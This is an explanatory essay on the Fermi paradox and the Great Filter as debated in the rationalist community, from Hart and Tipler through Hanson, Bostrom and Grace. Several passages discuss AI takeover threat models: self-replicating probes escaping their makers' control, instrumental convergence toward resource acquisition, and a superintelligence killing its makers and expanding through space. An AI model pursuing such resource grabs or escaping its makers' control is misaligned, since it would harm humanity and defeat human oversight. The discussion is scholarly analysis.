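# Superintelligence and the Fermi paradox in the rationalist community: the arguments and how to judge them

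## The silent sky, superintelligence and the rationalist community

The Fermi paradox is the conflict between the expectation that technological civilizations are common and old, and the fact that astronomers have found no sign of them. The Milky Way holds about a hundred billion stars, many of them billions of years older than the Sun. A civilization with a head start of a few million years would have had time to cross the galaxy at well below the speed of light.

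Since 1996, a loose group of writers and researchers who call themselves rationalists has argued about what this silence implies for the future of intelligence on Earth. Much of the argument is about superintelligence, an artificial system that far exceeds human ability in practically every field. Some rationalists suspect that such systems destroy the civilizations that build them, which would explain the silence. Others agree that the systems are dangerous but think this is a bad explanation for the silence.

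### From Fermi's question to Hart's argument

In the summer of 1950, the physicist Enrico Fermi had lunch at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, with Emil Konopinski, Edward Teller and Herbert York. They had talked about flying saucers on the way there. At the table, Fermi suddenly asked where everybody was, and the others laughed because they understood that he meant extraterrestrials. *Where Is Everybody?*, a 1985 Los Alamos report by Jones, prints letters from all three companions. In the fullest letter, York recalled that Fermi worked through a chain of probabilities, from Earth-like planets to the lifetime of high technology, and concluded that visitors should have come long ago and many times over. Fermi then offered reasons why they had not. Interstellar flight might be impossible, or never worth the effort, or technological civilizations might not last long enough to manage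 it. York added that he was hazy about these last remarks.

Fermi never published anything on the subject, and Gray (2016), in *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox*, traces the phrase "Fermi paradox" in print only to 1977. Gray argues that Fermi doubted interstellar travel, did not doubt that aliens exist, and saw nothing paradoxical in their absence. The last claim is doubtful because, according to York's letter, Fermi concluded that Earth should have had many visitors, which is most of the paradox. Gray's extract from the letter begins just after that sentence. But Gray is right that someone else made the argument people now attribute to Fermi.

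The argument comes from the astronomer Michael Hart's paper *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth* (1975). Hart began from the observation, which he labelled "Fact A", that there are no intelligent beings from outer space on Earth now. He argued that if such beings existed elsewhere in the galaxy, some would have developed space travel and settled the galaxy, including Earth. Since none are here, he concluded that they do not exist. He spends most of the paper trying to rule out other explanations for Fact A.

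Hart doubted both that interstellar travel is too hard and that nobody has had time to cross the galaxy. He calculated that a fusion-powered ship travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would need about nine times its own weight in fuel to speed up and slow down again, which he thought modest. If a species settled the nearest hundred stars and each colony later sent out ships of its own, the frontier would move outward at up to a tenth of light speed. It would cross most of the galaxy in 650,000 years, or about twice that if colonies paused between voyages for as long as a voyage takes. The galaxy is around ten billion years old, which is 5,000 times as long as even a generous estimate of two million years for the crossing. For lack of time to be the explanation, the first spacefaring species must have taken some 5,000 of these two-million-year periods to appear, and humanity must have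 followed within one. Hart considered that too great a coincidence.

The remaining possibility is that extraterrestrials chose not to come, or destroyed themselves first. Hart's answer has lasted better than the rest of his paper. A taste for spiritual contemplation might explain why the inhabitants of one planet stayed at home in 600,000 BC, but not why their descendants stayed at home a thousand years later, or why nobody came from any other star. An explanation based on behaviour has to hold for every species at every stage of its history. Hart applied the same standard to nuclear war, which might have destroyed one or two civilizations, but hardly all of 10,000.

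Gray objects that the argument rests on several guesses, including that Earth would be one of the settled worlds and that the settlers would still be here after millions or billions of years. He remarks that two hundred years ago, people could have said that dinosaurs are not here. His objection is a reason to be less confident in Hart's conclusion, but it doesn't remove the puzzle, because each guess could be wrong in many cases and still leave somebody who arrived and stayed.

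### Tipler's machines and the reply

Hart's colonists were living beings, and he mentioned robots in only one sentence. Five years later, the mathematical physicist Frank Tipler (1980) replaced them with machines in *Els éssers intel·ligents extraterrestres no existeixen*, the Catalan text of "Extraterrestrial Intelligent Beings Do Not Exist". Ornstein (1982) observed in *Extraterrestrial intelligence*, a letter to *Physics Today*, that this change removed both the cost of keeping travellers alive and the problem of their fragility.

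Tipler's machine is a self-replicating probe, a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from material it finds, so that a few launches could reach a whole galaxy. The mathematician John von Neumann had already shown that a machine could, in principle, build anything, including itself. *More Recent Developments*, a chapter in a history of self-replicating machines, credits J. D. Bernal with the idea of a self-reproducing spacecraft some 45 years before Michael Arbib proposed in 1974 that such machines could carry messages between the stars. Tipler added the argument that the absence of such probes in our solar system is evidence against other intelligent life in the galaxy.

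On arrival the probe mines asteroids and comets, builds several copies of itself and sends them on to the next stars. If stars are five light-years apart, a probe at a twentieth of light speed takes 100 years to travel between them, and Tipler allowed another 100 for building the copies. At five light-years every 200 years, the probes would spread across the galaxy in about four million years. With the far slower rockets of 1980, he got 300 million years, still a small part of the galaxy's age. He put the price at about three billion dollars, a tenth of the Apollo programme, because the senders pay only for the first few probes. He thought humanity lacked the necessary computer, since each probe needed intelligence comparable to a human's, and he cited experts who expected such machines within a century.

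Machine intelligence entered the Fermi paradox in 1980, well before there was a rationalist community, and so did the worry about controlling the machines. Tipler considered whether a species might refuse to build probes for fear that a copying error would free one from its makers' control. He gave three replies. Engineers could integrate the controlling program so closely with the rest that a copy without it would not work. Colonies could hunt down any probes that escaped control. Or the makers might not mind, since a probe with human-level intelligence would be a person made of metal, with a claim to its freedom. He also pointed out that probes would carry on exploring after the civilization that launched them had died.

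The argument had consequences outside astronomy. Senator William Proxmire cited Tipler when he killed NASA's search for extraterrestrial signals in 1981.

Carl Sagan and William Newman replied in 1983, and their best-known objection is that no prudent civilization would build self-replicating probes. In *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, Wiley (2011) describes their fear that a mutated probe might attack its home world, or might copy itself until it had converted all the matter in the galaxy into probes. Wiley thinks this fear is overblown. Filling the galaxy takes roughly a hundred billion copies, one per star, while a human body goes through about 100,000 times as many cell divisions in a lifetime and often never develops cancer. Engineers should do better than evolution did because they can plan ahead. The comparison depends on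 probes copying themselves at least as reliably as cells do, which nobody can check.

A simpler objection to the reply, which comes from Hart, is that caution can explain the silence only if every civilization stays cautious forever. Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, cites a later name for explanations that need every civilization to behave alike, the "monocultural fallacy". Sagan and Newman also suggested other explanations, such as a slower and patchier expansion that leaves some regions untouched, and astronomers have been simulating versions of that one ever since. Ellery (2022), in *Self-replicating probes are imminent*, judges that neither side clearly won the exchange.

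### Superintelligence and the pull of resources

Tipler's argument requires only machines about as clever as people. Rationalists debate much cleverer machines, and the route to them that they most often discuss is older than Tipler's paper. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1966) imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest human in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", a term that now covers any rapid rise in machine ability driven by machines improving machines. He thought that human survival depended on building the first ultraintelligent machine soon. He added the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under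 control.

How fast the process would run, and whether it would stall, are separate questions. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) starts from Good's paragraph and treats it as a question about returns on investment, meaning how much extra ability a system gains by using its present ability to improve itself. For the Fermi debate, what a superintelligence does once it exists matters more than how quickly it develops, because a century is negligible on galactic timescales.

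The usual answer comes from two theses that the philosopher Nick Bostrom defended in *The superintelligent will* (2012). The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a very clever machine need not have humane aims. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals will pursue many of the same intermediate ones, because some things, such as matter and energy, are useful to nearly all of them. A machine whose only goal is to compute as many digits of pi as possible could compute more with more computers. Earth has a limited amount of material for building them, and other star systems have far more. A self-replicating probe would use almost no resources compared with those it brought in. A note in the same paper considers a machine that cares less about the future than the present. It gives little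 weight today to resources it would gain in the distant future, but it gives equally little weight to the resources it would spend on probes then, so it still has no reason to stop sending them.

None of this makes expansion certain. A machine built to compute a thousand digits and then switch off would have little reason to seek the resources of a second star. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow tested the convergence thesis using decision theory, assuming that a machine's desires are picked at random. He found biases, including one towards choices that leave less to chance and one towards preserving the machine's existing desires, but neither is the same as a desire to expand through space. The case for expansion is best read as a claim about machines with open-ended goals, and how many superintelligences would have such goals is unsettled.

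### The rationalist community

The people who connected these two subjects first met on the Extropians mailing list, a 1990s forum for people who hoped technology would overcome ageing, scarcity and most other limits on human life. Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, all posted there regularly. In 1996 Hanson began the community's own debate about the silent sky with the Great Filter, his name for whatever makes it so unlikely that dead matter gives rise to life that spreads visibly through space. In 2000 Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that at first aimed to bring about superintelligence and later devoted itself to the danger of building it badly. It was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013.

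Hanson and Yudkowsky were the main writers on Overcoming Bias, a blog started in 2006 about errors of reasoning. In 2009 Yudkowsky moved his writing to a new site, LessWrong, which became the community's centre. Any member can post there, and readers vote posts up or down. Effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time, developed alongside the rationalist community. The two share many members and a concern about AI, and the same essay often appears on both forums. Much of the debate about the Fermi paradox took place in posts and comments on these sites, and few of the participants were astronomers.

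### Bayes's rule

What these writers have in common is a habit of treating belief as a matter of degree, and of using Bayes's rule to revise it. In its handiest form the rule reads:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under another.

Suppose a man thinks his neighbour is three times as likely to be at home as out, which means odds of 3 to 1, or a 75% chance that she is at home. He rings her bell and nobody answers. She answers nine times in ten when she is at home, so the probability of silence is 0.1 if she is at home and 1 if she is out. Dividing the first probability by the second gives a likelihood ratio of 0.1. Multiplying the original odds by this ratio gives 3 to 10, so he should now think there is about a 23% chance that she is at home.

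Now suppose the bell is so faint that she hears it only one time in ten. Silence has a probability of 0.9 if she is at home, so the ratio is 0.9, and he should lower his estimate only to 73%. Failing to find something is evidence of its absence, and that evidence is stronger the more likely the search was to succeed. Radio searches for extraterrestrials have so far been like the faint bell. Gray notes that surveys of much of the sky had covered 0.3 gigahertz of a usable window that runs from 1 to 10 gigahertz. Hart's Fact A carries more weight because it does not depend on anybody having listened.

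The rule also shows when evidence is useless. The unanswered bell doesn't help the man work out whether his neighbour is at work or on holiday. Silence is certain in both cases, so the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change.

### Two claims to keep apart

Even if AI could destroy a civilization, it does not follow that AI explains why the sky is silent. The danger is real if even one civilization, such as ours, might build a superintelligence that kills it. To meet Hart's standard, the explanation has to apply to practically every civilization that ever got that far. It also has to account for what happened to the machines.

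An empty sky is evidence for AI killing civilizations only if it is more probable when AI kills them than when it does not, and that depends on what the machine does after its makers are dead. Sagan and Newman's runaway probe is about as dangerous as a machine can be, but if anyone had ever released one nearby, the galaxy would be full of probes. Their explanation for the silence was that everyone was too afraid of such a machine to build it. A superintelligence that killed its makers and then went after the resources of other stars would also spread through the galaxy. Kipping calculates that if anything of the kind spreads at a tenth of light speed, about one outbreak per million galaxies would have been enough to overrun half the universe by now.

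## The Great Filter argument, 1996 to 2008

Robin Hanson built the Great Filter argument on the single observation that nothing has overrun our part of the universe. The argument grew out of NASA's announcement in August 1996 that it had found traces of ancient life in a meteorite from Mars, which led members of the Extropians list to discuss the implications. In *Mars life implications* (1996), Hanson found it improbable that life had gone from nothing to complex cells in the few hundred million years after Earth and Mars cooled, and suspected that life had come from elsewhere. A day later, in *Re: Mars life implications* (1996), he told the list that he hadn't really explained his reasoning, so he had written a short paper about it that morning.

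Hanson called the paper "The Great Filter" and kept changing it. In a message of 20 August 1996, he apologized, saying that if ten people had read it, they had probably read ten different versions. The version people now cite is *The Great Filter* (1998).

### From full niches to an empty sky

Hanson began with life on Earth, which has spread into every niche it could reach. Only a few individuals need to try a new niche, even if the rest of their species has no interest, and those who succeed leave more descendants. Similarly, when imperial China closed itself to exploration, Europeans explored instead. Hanson expected our descendants to do the same once they could travel between the stars. Michael Wiik, another member of the list, thought they might prefer to explore virtual worlds. Hanson replied on 13 August 1996 that people living in virtual reality would still want more hardware to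 run it on, and that a single ambitious person could probably start an expansion.

The technology also seemed feasible to Hanson, since a rich enough society could nearly build slow, self-sufficient starships already. Within a few centuries, he thought, self-reproducing machine intelligences weighing less than a kilogram might make the journey much faster. So Hanson's colonists, like Tipler's, were machines. They could be artificial minds or "uploads", which are human minds copied into computers. He gave our descendants a better than one in a thousand chance of starting to expand at close to the speed of light within a million years.

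Colonists who wanted matter and energy would leave visible signs. A swarm of solar collectors would change a star's light, and a more advanced civilization might take the star apart. But nobody has dismantled Jupiter or rebuilt our asteroid belt, and astronomers explain distant stars and galaxies very well without assuming that anyone is using them. Hanson considered whether civilizations might be hiding and found the idea hard to defend. Probes sent to destroy other life would do better if they also settled the systems they visited, because they could then make more probes. A civilization might set aside part of space as a nature reserve, but keeping colonists out of nearly everything we can see would take a remarkable amount of policing.

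He then listed the steps from dead matter to visible expansion, as a best guess that he did not intend to be complete:

1. The right star system, including organic chemicals
2. Something that reproduces, such as RNA
3. Simple single-celled life
4. Complex single-celled life
5. Sexual reproduction
6. Multicellular life
7. Big-brained animals that use tools
8. Humanity's present stage
9. A "colonization explosion" that spreads visibly through space

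Scientists had a plausible story about each step up to the present, and technological optimists had one about the last step. Hanson concluded that at least one of these stories is wrong, because if they were all right, someone from elsewhere would have reached Earth by now.

An appendix works out how improbable the whole path must be. Let F(t) be the probability, per unit of volume, that a region of space has launched an expanding civilization by time t after the Big Bang. If the expansion travels at nearly the speed of light, a civilization x light-years away can have reached us only if it set out at least x years ago. Adding up all distances gives

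expected arrivals = ∫ 4πx² F(T − x) dx, from x = 0 to x = T

where T is the age of the universe, less a million years. The integral covers our past light cone, meaning every place and time from which light could have reached us by now. Since we see no arrivals, the total is unlikely to be much more than one. Dividing by the number of stars in the visible universe, Hanson got a chance of at most about 1 in 10²² that any one star ever gives rise to such an expansion. If the fastest possible ships are slow, fewer civilizations could have got here and the filter can be smaller.

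### Why an easy past is bad news

The figure of 1 in 10²² applies to the whole path, so the more probable the steps behind us were, the less probable the steps ahead must be. If one star in a thousand produces a civilization like ours, then at most about one such civilization in 10¹⁹ can go on to expand, and there is no obvious reason why ours should be the one. If only one star in 10²² gets as far as we have, the sky would be empty however well civilizations did afterwards, and we could infer nothing about our prospects from the silence. People call an obstacle before humanity's present stage an early filter, and one after it a late filter.

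If life, complex cells and intelligence arise easily, then something later must stop civilizations from visibly spreading through space, which makes our own future look worse. For the same reason, Hanson thought that a radio signal from extraterrestrials would be bad news, and worse if it came from nearby. He still recommended searching, because silence would be reassuring and a signal would be a useful warning. Astronomers usually justify the search by what extraterrestrials might tell us.

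A late filter does not have to kill anyone. In Hanson's "optimistic" future, some of our descendants eventually colonize space, and a permanent ban on colonization would prevent that as surely as a war. An early filter does not guarantee safety, because the only civilization in the visible universe could still destroy itself.

The number is also so large that it rules out many explanations that would otherwise seem good. Hanson thought it possible, though unlikely, that nuclear war or ecological collapse destroys all but one in a million worlds at our stage. Even that would leave a factor of 10¹⁶ to explain. Sagan and Newman had proposed that civilizations either destroy themselves or lose interest in aggression and territory. Hanson replied that practically every civilization would have to do one or the other, and that Sagan and Newman had given no reason to expect this.

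In a message of 22 August 1996, Bostrom wrote that Hanson trusted social science too much. With superhuman AI and direct control over their own motives, he argued, future societies might be far more stable than any in history, and some might permanently suppress the urge to colonize. Hanson replied two days later that if even one civilization in a thousand did not suppress it, an enormous filter would remain. He added that the more ways people can differ, the more likely it is that someone will try to colonize. Bostrom's doubt about prediction is reasonable, but ignorance of how posthuman societies behave is a poor reason to think they all behave alike.

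Hanson guessed that most of the filter lies in the evolution of life and intelligence, the steps he thought people understood least. He also looked for explanations in physics. Travel between stars might be effectively impossible, or the universe might be much smaller than it looks. Advanced civilizations might also make new universes for themselves, by a process violent enough to stop anyone nearby from leaving by ordinary space travel.

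### Five locks in an hour

An obvious objection to an early filter is that the steps happened too fast. If complex cells should take trillions of years to evolve, it is surprising that Earth produced them in less than two billion. Hanson raised this objection himself on 20 August 1996, when list member John Clark suggested that most intelligent animals might be stuck in the sea or have no hands. By 22 August he had changed his mind. His message that day contains the first version of an example about doing several tasks in an hour, which became an example about locks in the essay.

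Hanson considered a person who has one hour to open five locks, in order, by trying combinations. The locks have from one to five dials, and each extra dial makes a lock ten times harder to open. The person will usually fail, but Hanson calculated how long each lock takes on the rare occasions when the person opens all five in time.

| Dials | Expected time, with no deadline | Average time when all five open within the hour |
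|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 hours | 0.0096 hours |
| 2 | 0.1 hours | 0.075 hours |
| 3 | 1 hour | 0.20 hours |
| 4 | 10 hours | 0.24 hours |
| 5 | 100 hours | 0.24 hours |

The easy locks take about as long as usual. But the five-dial lock takes no longer than the four-dial lock, even though it is ten times harder. On average, 0.24 hours are left at the end.

The reason is that a lock with an expected time of 100 hours is almost as likely to open in the last minute of the hour as in the first. Its difficulty affects how likely it is to open within the hour, but has almost no effect on which minute it opens in. The chance of finishing hard step i within a short time t is about fᵢt, where fᵢ is small if the step is difficult. The joint probability density for the steps' durations is therefore about f₁ × f₂ × f₃ and so on, which does not depend on the durations themselves. The only remaining constraint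 is that the durations fit into the available time, and it applies equally to every hard step. So the hard steps and the spare time at the end are equally long on average.

A hard step in this sense is an evolutionary transition whose expected waiting time is longer than the time a planet stays habitable. If there are n hard steps, the mth should come, on average, m/(n + 1) of the way through the habitable period. An astronomically improbable step would therefore leave the same kind of gap in the fossil record as a merely difficult one. This answers the objection about speed, but we also cannot infer how hard a step was from the length of the gap.

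The model came from the physicist Brandon Carter, who in 1983 noticed that humans appeared about halfway through the Sun's expected life of ten billion years. If intelligence usually evolved much faster than that, we should expect to find ourselves on a younger planet. If it usually took about as long as a star lasts, the match between two unrelated processes would be a coincidence. Carter preferred a third explanation, that intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve than any star lasts, so it tends to appear late on the few planets where it appears at all. He first thought there were one or two hard steps. *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (Carter 2007) raised the number. Newer estimates that Earth will be habitable for a total of only five or six billion years also suggest more steps, because they put us nearer the end of the habitable period.

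Hanson applied the model to the fossil record and arrived at seven to nine hard steps, about 0.3 billion years apart. He then added two obstacles, having the right star system and surviving the present, that a planet gets only one chance to pass. With nine hard steps, that makes eleven obstacles. If each stops 99 candidates in 100, 1 in 10²² gets through, which is the required number. The model also predicted that Earth would remain habitable for only about another 0.3 billion years. Current estimates centre on about a billion, which fits fewer hard steps.

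This shows how an enormous filter could be hidden in our past, but it is not evidence that one is there. A step with an expected time of ten billion years is hard in Carter's sense but contributes very little to the filter. Hanson acknowledged the difference on 23 August 1996, when he told the list that for the Great Filter "hard" meant a trillion years or more.

The objection about speed still has some force for recent steps. Bostrom argued in *Predictions from Philosophy?* (1997) that the step from humanoid apes to civilized humans must have been easy, because it took only about two million years. If hard steps last 0.3 billion years on average, fewer than one in a hundred would be over that quickly. Hanson allowed at most one hard step in the past hundred million years. Eric Watt Forste suggested on the list that this step was the ability to learn and pass on culture. Hanson replied on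 27 August 1996 that AI would then be very hard to develop, so uploads might come first. Uploads have not come first, but that is only weak evidence about evolution, since engineers trained their AI systems on text written by people who already had that ability.

### The challenge from Earth's history

The evidence for hard steps is largely that some innovations seem to have happened only once, and at fairly regular intervals. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, examined the five most popular candidates: the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus), animals, and humans. The average gap between them is 0.84 billion years, and the longest gap is only two or three times the shortest, much as the model predicts. But an innovation can appear to have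 happened only once for reasons other than being improbable.

Other examples may have died out. Biologists long believed that only the ancestor of algae and plants had turned a captured bacterium into a permanent organ of photosynthesis. Then they recognized that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done much the same thing around 100 million years ago. *Paulinella* has only three known photosynthetic species, and if they had lived and died out a billion years earlier, nobody would have known about them.

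Or the first success may have prevented a second. Once one group of bacteria was producing oxygen by photosynthesis, it may have outcompeted anything beginning to do the same. The oxygen also destroyed the chemical conditions in which life had first appeared, so life could not originate again, however easy it had been the first time.

That leaves the question of why humans came so late. Carter saw no reason for such a delay if intelligence evolves easily, but Mills and colleagues think he overlooked a geological one. Long-term human settlement needs more than half of today's level of oxygen, and the atmosphere reached that level for good only about 400 million years ago, after 91% of Earth's history so far. A lack of oxygen probably also delayed animals and, until more than two billion years ago, eukaryotes. On this account, evolution kept pace with a slowly changing planet, and humans appeared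 near the end of Earth's habitable period because only then could they breathe the air. Mills and colleagues present this as a testable alternative to the hard-steps model, not a refutation of it.

Mills and colleagues also write that the Great Filter depends on the hard-steps model, but this is only half right. Hanson inferred that a filter exists from the empty sky, without mentioning hard steps. He needed them to argue that most of the filter may be behind us. If the steps were all easy and planets like the early Earth are common, there is still a filter, but it is probably ahead of us. Mills and colleagues would not accept this, because they doubt that there is much of a silence to explain. They point out that most people who search for signals are not puzzled at having found none after looking at so little. This is a good answer about radio signals, but it is much weaker as an answer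 to Hart's Fact A.

Their account does leave room for an early filter that is geological rather than biological. Earth may have started with an unusual mass, composition or orbit, or the rise of oxygen may have been unlikely.

Andrew Watson, an Earth scientist who has worked on the model for years, accepts the delays but keeps the hard steps. In *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* (2025), he changed the formula so that evolution has to pause after some steps while the planet catches up. If the pauses total Δ, the last of n steps should come at

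(n × habitable period + Δ) / (n + 1)

Four hard steps best fit the timing of humanity's arrival if the habitable period is 5.7 billion years with no pauses, or two or three steps if there are pauses of 1.5 billion years. Watson's candidates for these steps are oxygen-producing photosynthesis, eukaryotes and humans. With so few steps, each would have to be vastly less likely than Hanson's one in a hundred for biology to supply most of the filter.

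Telescopes may settle some of this. Watson expects almost no planets to have oxygen-rich atmospheres like ours, while Mills and colleagues expect them to be common among Earth-like planets that are old enough. Chemistry without life can also make oxygen, so convincing evidence of life would be oxygen together with a gas it normally destroys, such as methane. By Hanson's reasoning, finding many such planets would be bad news for humanity. Biologists still discuss his list, and *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) considers its nine steps alongside Carter's original proposal and the critique by Mills and colleagues.

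### A late filter meets the Singularity

Hanson's essay argues that a late filter should make us take the risks of nuclear war, ecological collapse and physics experiments more seriously. Hanson describes machine intelligence as a means of expansion and as something that might make our descendants safe from ecological collapse. Other people on the list connected the argument to dangerous AI within weeks.

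On 21 September 1996, in *Re: The Great Filter*, Hara Ra suggested that the filter might lie ahead, at the Singularity, the list's name for the moment when machine intelligence overtakes ours and the future becomes hard to predict. Hara Ra wrote that AIs would have to be both benevolent and able to contain or eliminate ruthless systems, or "the whole thing comes down". One such system was "grey goo", a swarm of microscopic machines that make copies of themselves from whatever they touch.

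Hanson replied the same day but did not address the point about AI. He wrote that if the filter lies ahead, our chance of ever starting a wave of colonization is only about 1 in 10²⁰. He called this "a truly terrifying prospect" for an extropian and said people ought to become obsessed with finding and avoiding disasters. His figure assumes that nearly all of the filter is still ahead. If it is divided between past and future, our odds are better, though they could still be very bad. His advice is also awkward, because any earlier civilization with a telescope could have seen an empty sky and drawn the same conclusion. If the filter is late, then, this warning has hardly ever helped.

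Yudkowsky argued against the AI version in 1999, while hoping for a Singularity. In a message that January, he observed that a Singularity might explain the absence of ordinary aliens, and the lack of a Singularity might explain the absence of superintelligences, but it is difficult to explain both at once. Yudkowsky (1999) then attacked what he called the simple Singularity theory of the filter in *Hiveminds and the Great Filter*. He guessed that at least one species in a thousand, perhaps a hivelike one, would be cooperative enough to decide against building superintelligence and keep to that decision. Some of these species would also be relentless colonizers. Even if only one species in 100,000 met all the conditions, he thought, one should have arisen in our galaxy or a nearby one more than a billion years ago.

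The numbers are guesses about the psychology of species nobody has met. But the argument holds even if they are quite wrong, because a filter of 1 in 10²⁰ allows far fewer exceptions than they imply. When Robert Bradbury listed the possibility that the path to superintelligence is always fatal, Yudkowsky gave the same reply in September 1999. He had also asked that March why superintelligences with any goals in this universe would not expand at the speed of light, an early form of the main objection of the 2010s.

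### Bostrom's hopes for a dead Mars

Bostrom had followed the argument from the start. In a message of 13 August 1996, he recommended Hanson's paper to every transhumanist and asked what could block the conclusion that, if life had arisen independently on Mars, our far future is doomed. His 1997 essay set out four claims: primitive life has a fair chance of developing into something like human civilization; such a civilization, if it prospers for a few hundred years, will probably be able to build self-replicating probes; it then has a fair chance of using them to colonize space; and if the colonists had come past Earth, we would have noticed. If life also arose independently on Mars, Bostrom argued, at least one of the four is almost certainly false. By then other scientists were disputing whether the traces in the meteorite came from life.

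Bostrom (2008) brought the argument to a wide public in *Where Are They?*, an essay for *MIT Technology Review*. He hoped that the search for extraterrestrial life would find nothing. If life had begun twice independently in one solar system, it must have begun millions of times across the galaxy, so its origin could not be the filter. Fossils of more complex creatures would rule out more of the early steps, and the remains of something like a vertebrate would rule out most of the past as the filter's location. Bostrom thought that most readers would be thrilled by such a find, but that it would be by far the worst news ever to appear on a newspaper's front page.

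Bayes's rule supports him, with two qualifications. First, the life has to be independent of ours, since rocks travelling between the planets might have carried microbes. Second, finding Mars barren would be good news, but much weaker evidence than the bad news of finding life there. Suppose that, if life starts easily, half of all planets like the early Mars would develop it. A barren Mars is then only twice as probable if life rarely starts as if it starts easily. Independent life on Mars would be next to impossible if the origin of life were the filter, so finding it would practically rule that explanation out. How worried people should then be depends on how difficult they thought the later steps were. Someone who already believed that complex cells were the hard step would have little reason to change their mind because of Martian bacteria.

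Our own existence doesn't show that the early steps were easy. Bostrom argued that observers always find themselves on a planet where intelligence evolved, whether such planets are common or extremely rare, so it needn't be an amazing coincidence if Earth is the only one in the galaxy.

Bostrom then asked what a late filter could be. Like Hart, he wanted an explanation that covers virtually every advanced civilization, so a threat doesn't qualify just because it has a serious chance of destroying humanity. Asteroids and supervolcanoes don't qualify, because some civilizations would escape them. Neither does the fall of an empire, since a civilization that collapsed a thousand times could still have recovered and arrived here hundreds of millions of years ago. He thought the most likely candidate was a technology that nearly every advanced civilization discovers and almost none survive.

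Bostrom lists superintelligent AI with destructive goals among the possible catastrophes, between weapons based on nanotechnology and experiments in high-energy physics, but gives it no special attention. A few pages earlier, he describes AI controlling the self-replicating probes that could settle the galaxy. He does not ask whether an AI that had destroyed its makers might launch such probes itself.

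## Why hostile AI was rejected as the filter, 2010 to 2014

An AI that destroys its makers and then spreads through space cannot explain the silence, because its expansion would be visible and nobody has seen one. Bostrom listed destructive AI among the possible filters in 2008 without mentioning this problem. Katja Grace raised it in 2010, and for the next four years writers on Overcoming Bias and LessWrong restated it and looked for ways around it. Hostile AI here means a superintelligence whose goals conflict with its makers' survival, by intent or by accident. Writers in these years called it "unfriendly AI", or UFAI.

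### Disasters that leave something behind

In November 2010 Grace had just finished an honours thesis at the Australian National University on how to reason about the filter. In *Light cone eating AI explosions are not filters* (2010), she reviewed existential risks (disasters that would end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects) and ruled out as filters those that could not explain any of the silence.

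Some disasters are too big to be the filter. If we live in a computer simulation, someone could switch it off, and if empty space is not in its most stable state, a collapse could destroy space itself. But either disaster would have destroyed us along with everyone else. Other disasters kill people without stopping expansion into space. A superintelligence would presumably be better than humans at settling the stars, so the death of its makers would not leave space unsettled.

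Hanson had defined the filter as whatever prevents life from spreading visibly through space, and a spreading machine counts as life under this definition whether or not its makers are still alive. In *SIA says AI is no big threat*, Grace therefore treats an intelligence explosion that remakes the reachable universe as a star passing the entire filter. If humanity is about to cause one, nobody in roughly our past light cone has been in our position before, since an earlier explosion would have remade our surroundings too. The whole filter would therefore be behind us. A LessWrong commenter later remarked that whether an alien AI helps its makers or kills them matters no more to explaining the silence than whether the aliens have scales or feathers.

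The argument applies only to machines that expand. *Superintelligence 27*, a guide for an online reading group on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, limits it to the powerful kind of AI that Bostrom describes, which goes on to fill the universe with its own computers. The argument does not apply to a machine that killed everybody and then broke down, and most of the later objections are about such machines.

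Hanson took up Grace's point within days, in *Beware future filters* (2010). He had become more worried about the future that year because of another of her arguments, which infers from the number of observers in our situation that a late filter is likely. He also pointed out that even a small part of the filter still ahead of us would ruin our chances. Telescopes show more than 10²⁰ stars and no visible civilizations around them, so the filter must reduce the odds of colonization by at least twenty factors of ten. If a tenth of those factors are still to come, our chance of starting a wave of colonization is below 1%.

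Hanson asked what large disaster could lie ahead when nothing similar but smaller had happened in the past. He expected many readers to answer hostile AI, but he ruled it out because "we'd see the paperclips out there". This refers to a stock example in which a machine told to make as many paperclips as it can converts everything within reach. Hanson also ruled out a fast-spreading grey goo and descendants with values we would dislike, since neither would prevent expansion into space. The remaining risks from a survey by Bostrom were a slower grey goo, engineered pandemics, sudden extreme climate change, nuclear war, a totalitarian state that ends growth, and unfriendly aliens.

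This affected Hanson's advice, which was to build more and better refuges. Refuges can protect people from a war or a pandemic, but would be little use against a superintelligence, which would be intelligent enough to dig out the survivors. However, he found every disaster on his list improbable as a filter, and doubted that such disasters would stop other primates or mammals from evolving intelligence again. He still thought nearly all of the filter was most likely behind us, perhaps at the origin of life. If he was right, the silence gives no reason to move money from AI to refuges.

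### Does the silence make AI less dangerous?

In 2011 a LessWrong member used the Fermi paradox to argue for giving AI risk a lower priority. The member reasoned that we see no signs of intelligence in the sky, and in particular no paperclip makers using up the stars, so hostile AI is perhaps not the most dangerous existential risk. Another member called this one of the best single arguments against worrying about hostile AI, and complained that the Singularity Institute had not dealt with it properly.

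One reply was that the silence is a puzzle about colonizers in general. The Fermi paradox predates the idea of a paperclip maker and would remain even if superintelligence were impossible. Another reply was that getting as far as humanity has may be very difficult. We could then be the first civilization in our region, with no dead ones around us, and machine intelligence might well still be our biggest danger.

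Before considering the empty sky, a third commenter gave rough probabilities of 20% that intelligence is common and visible, 5% that it is common but invisible, 5% that it is common and destroys itself, and 70% that it is rare. An empty sky rules out the first possibility. Rescaling the rest to total 100% gives 87.5% for rarity and 6.25% for each of the other two, so the silence raises the probability of universal self-destruction by only 1.25 percentage points. The commenter started with such a low figure for self-destruction because each early step could easily be improbable by many factors of ten, whereas nuclear or biological weapons would have to kill practically every civilization, despite all their differences in biology and history, to reduce the odds as much.

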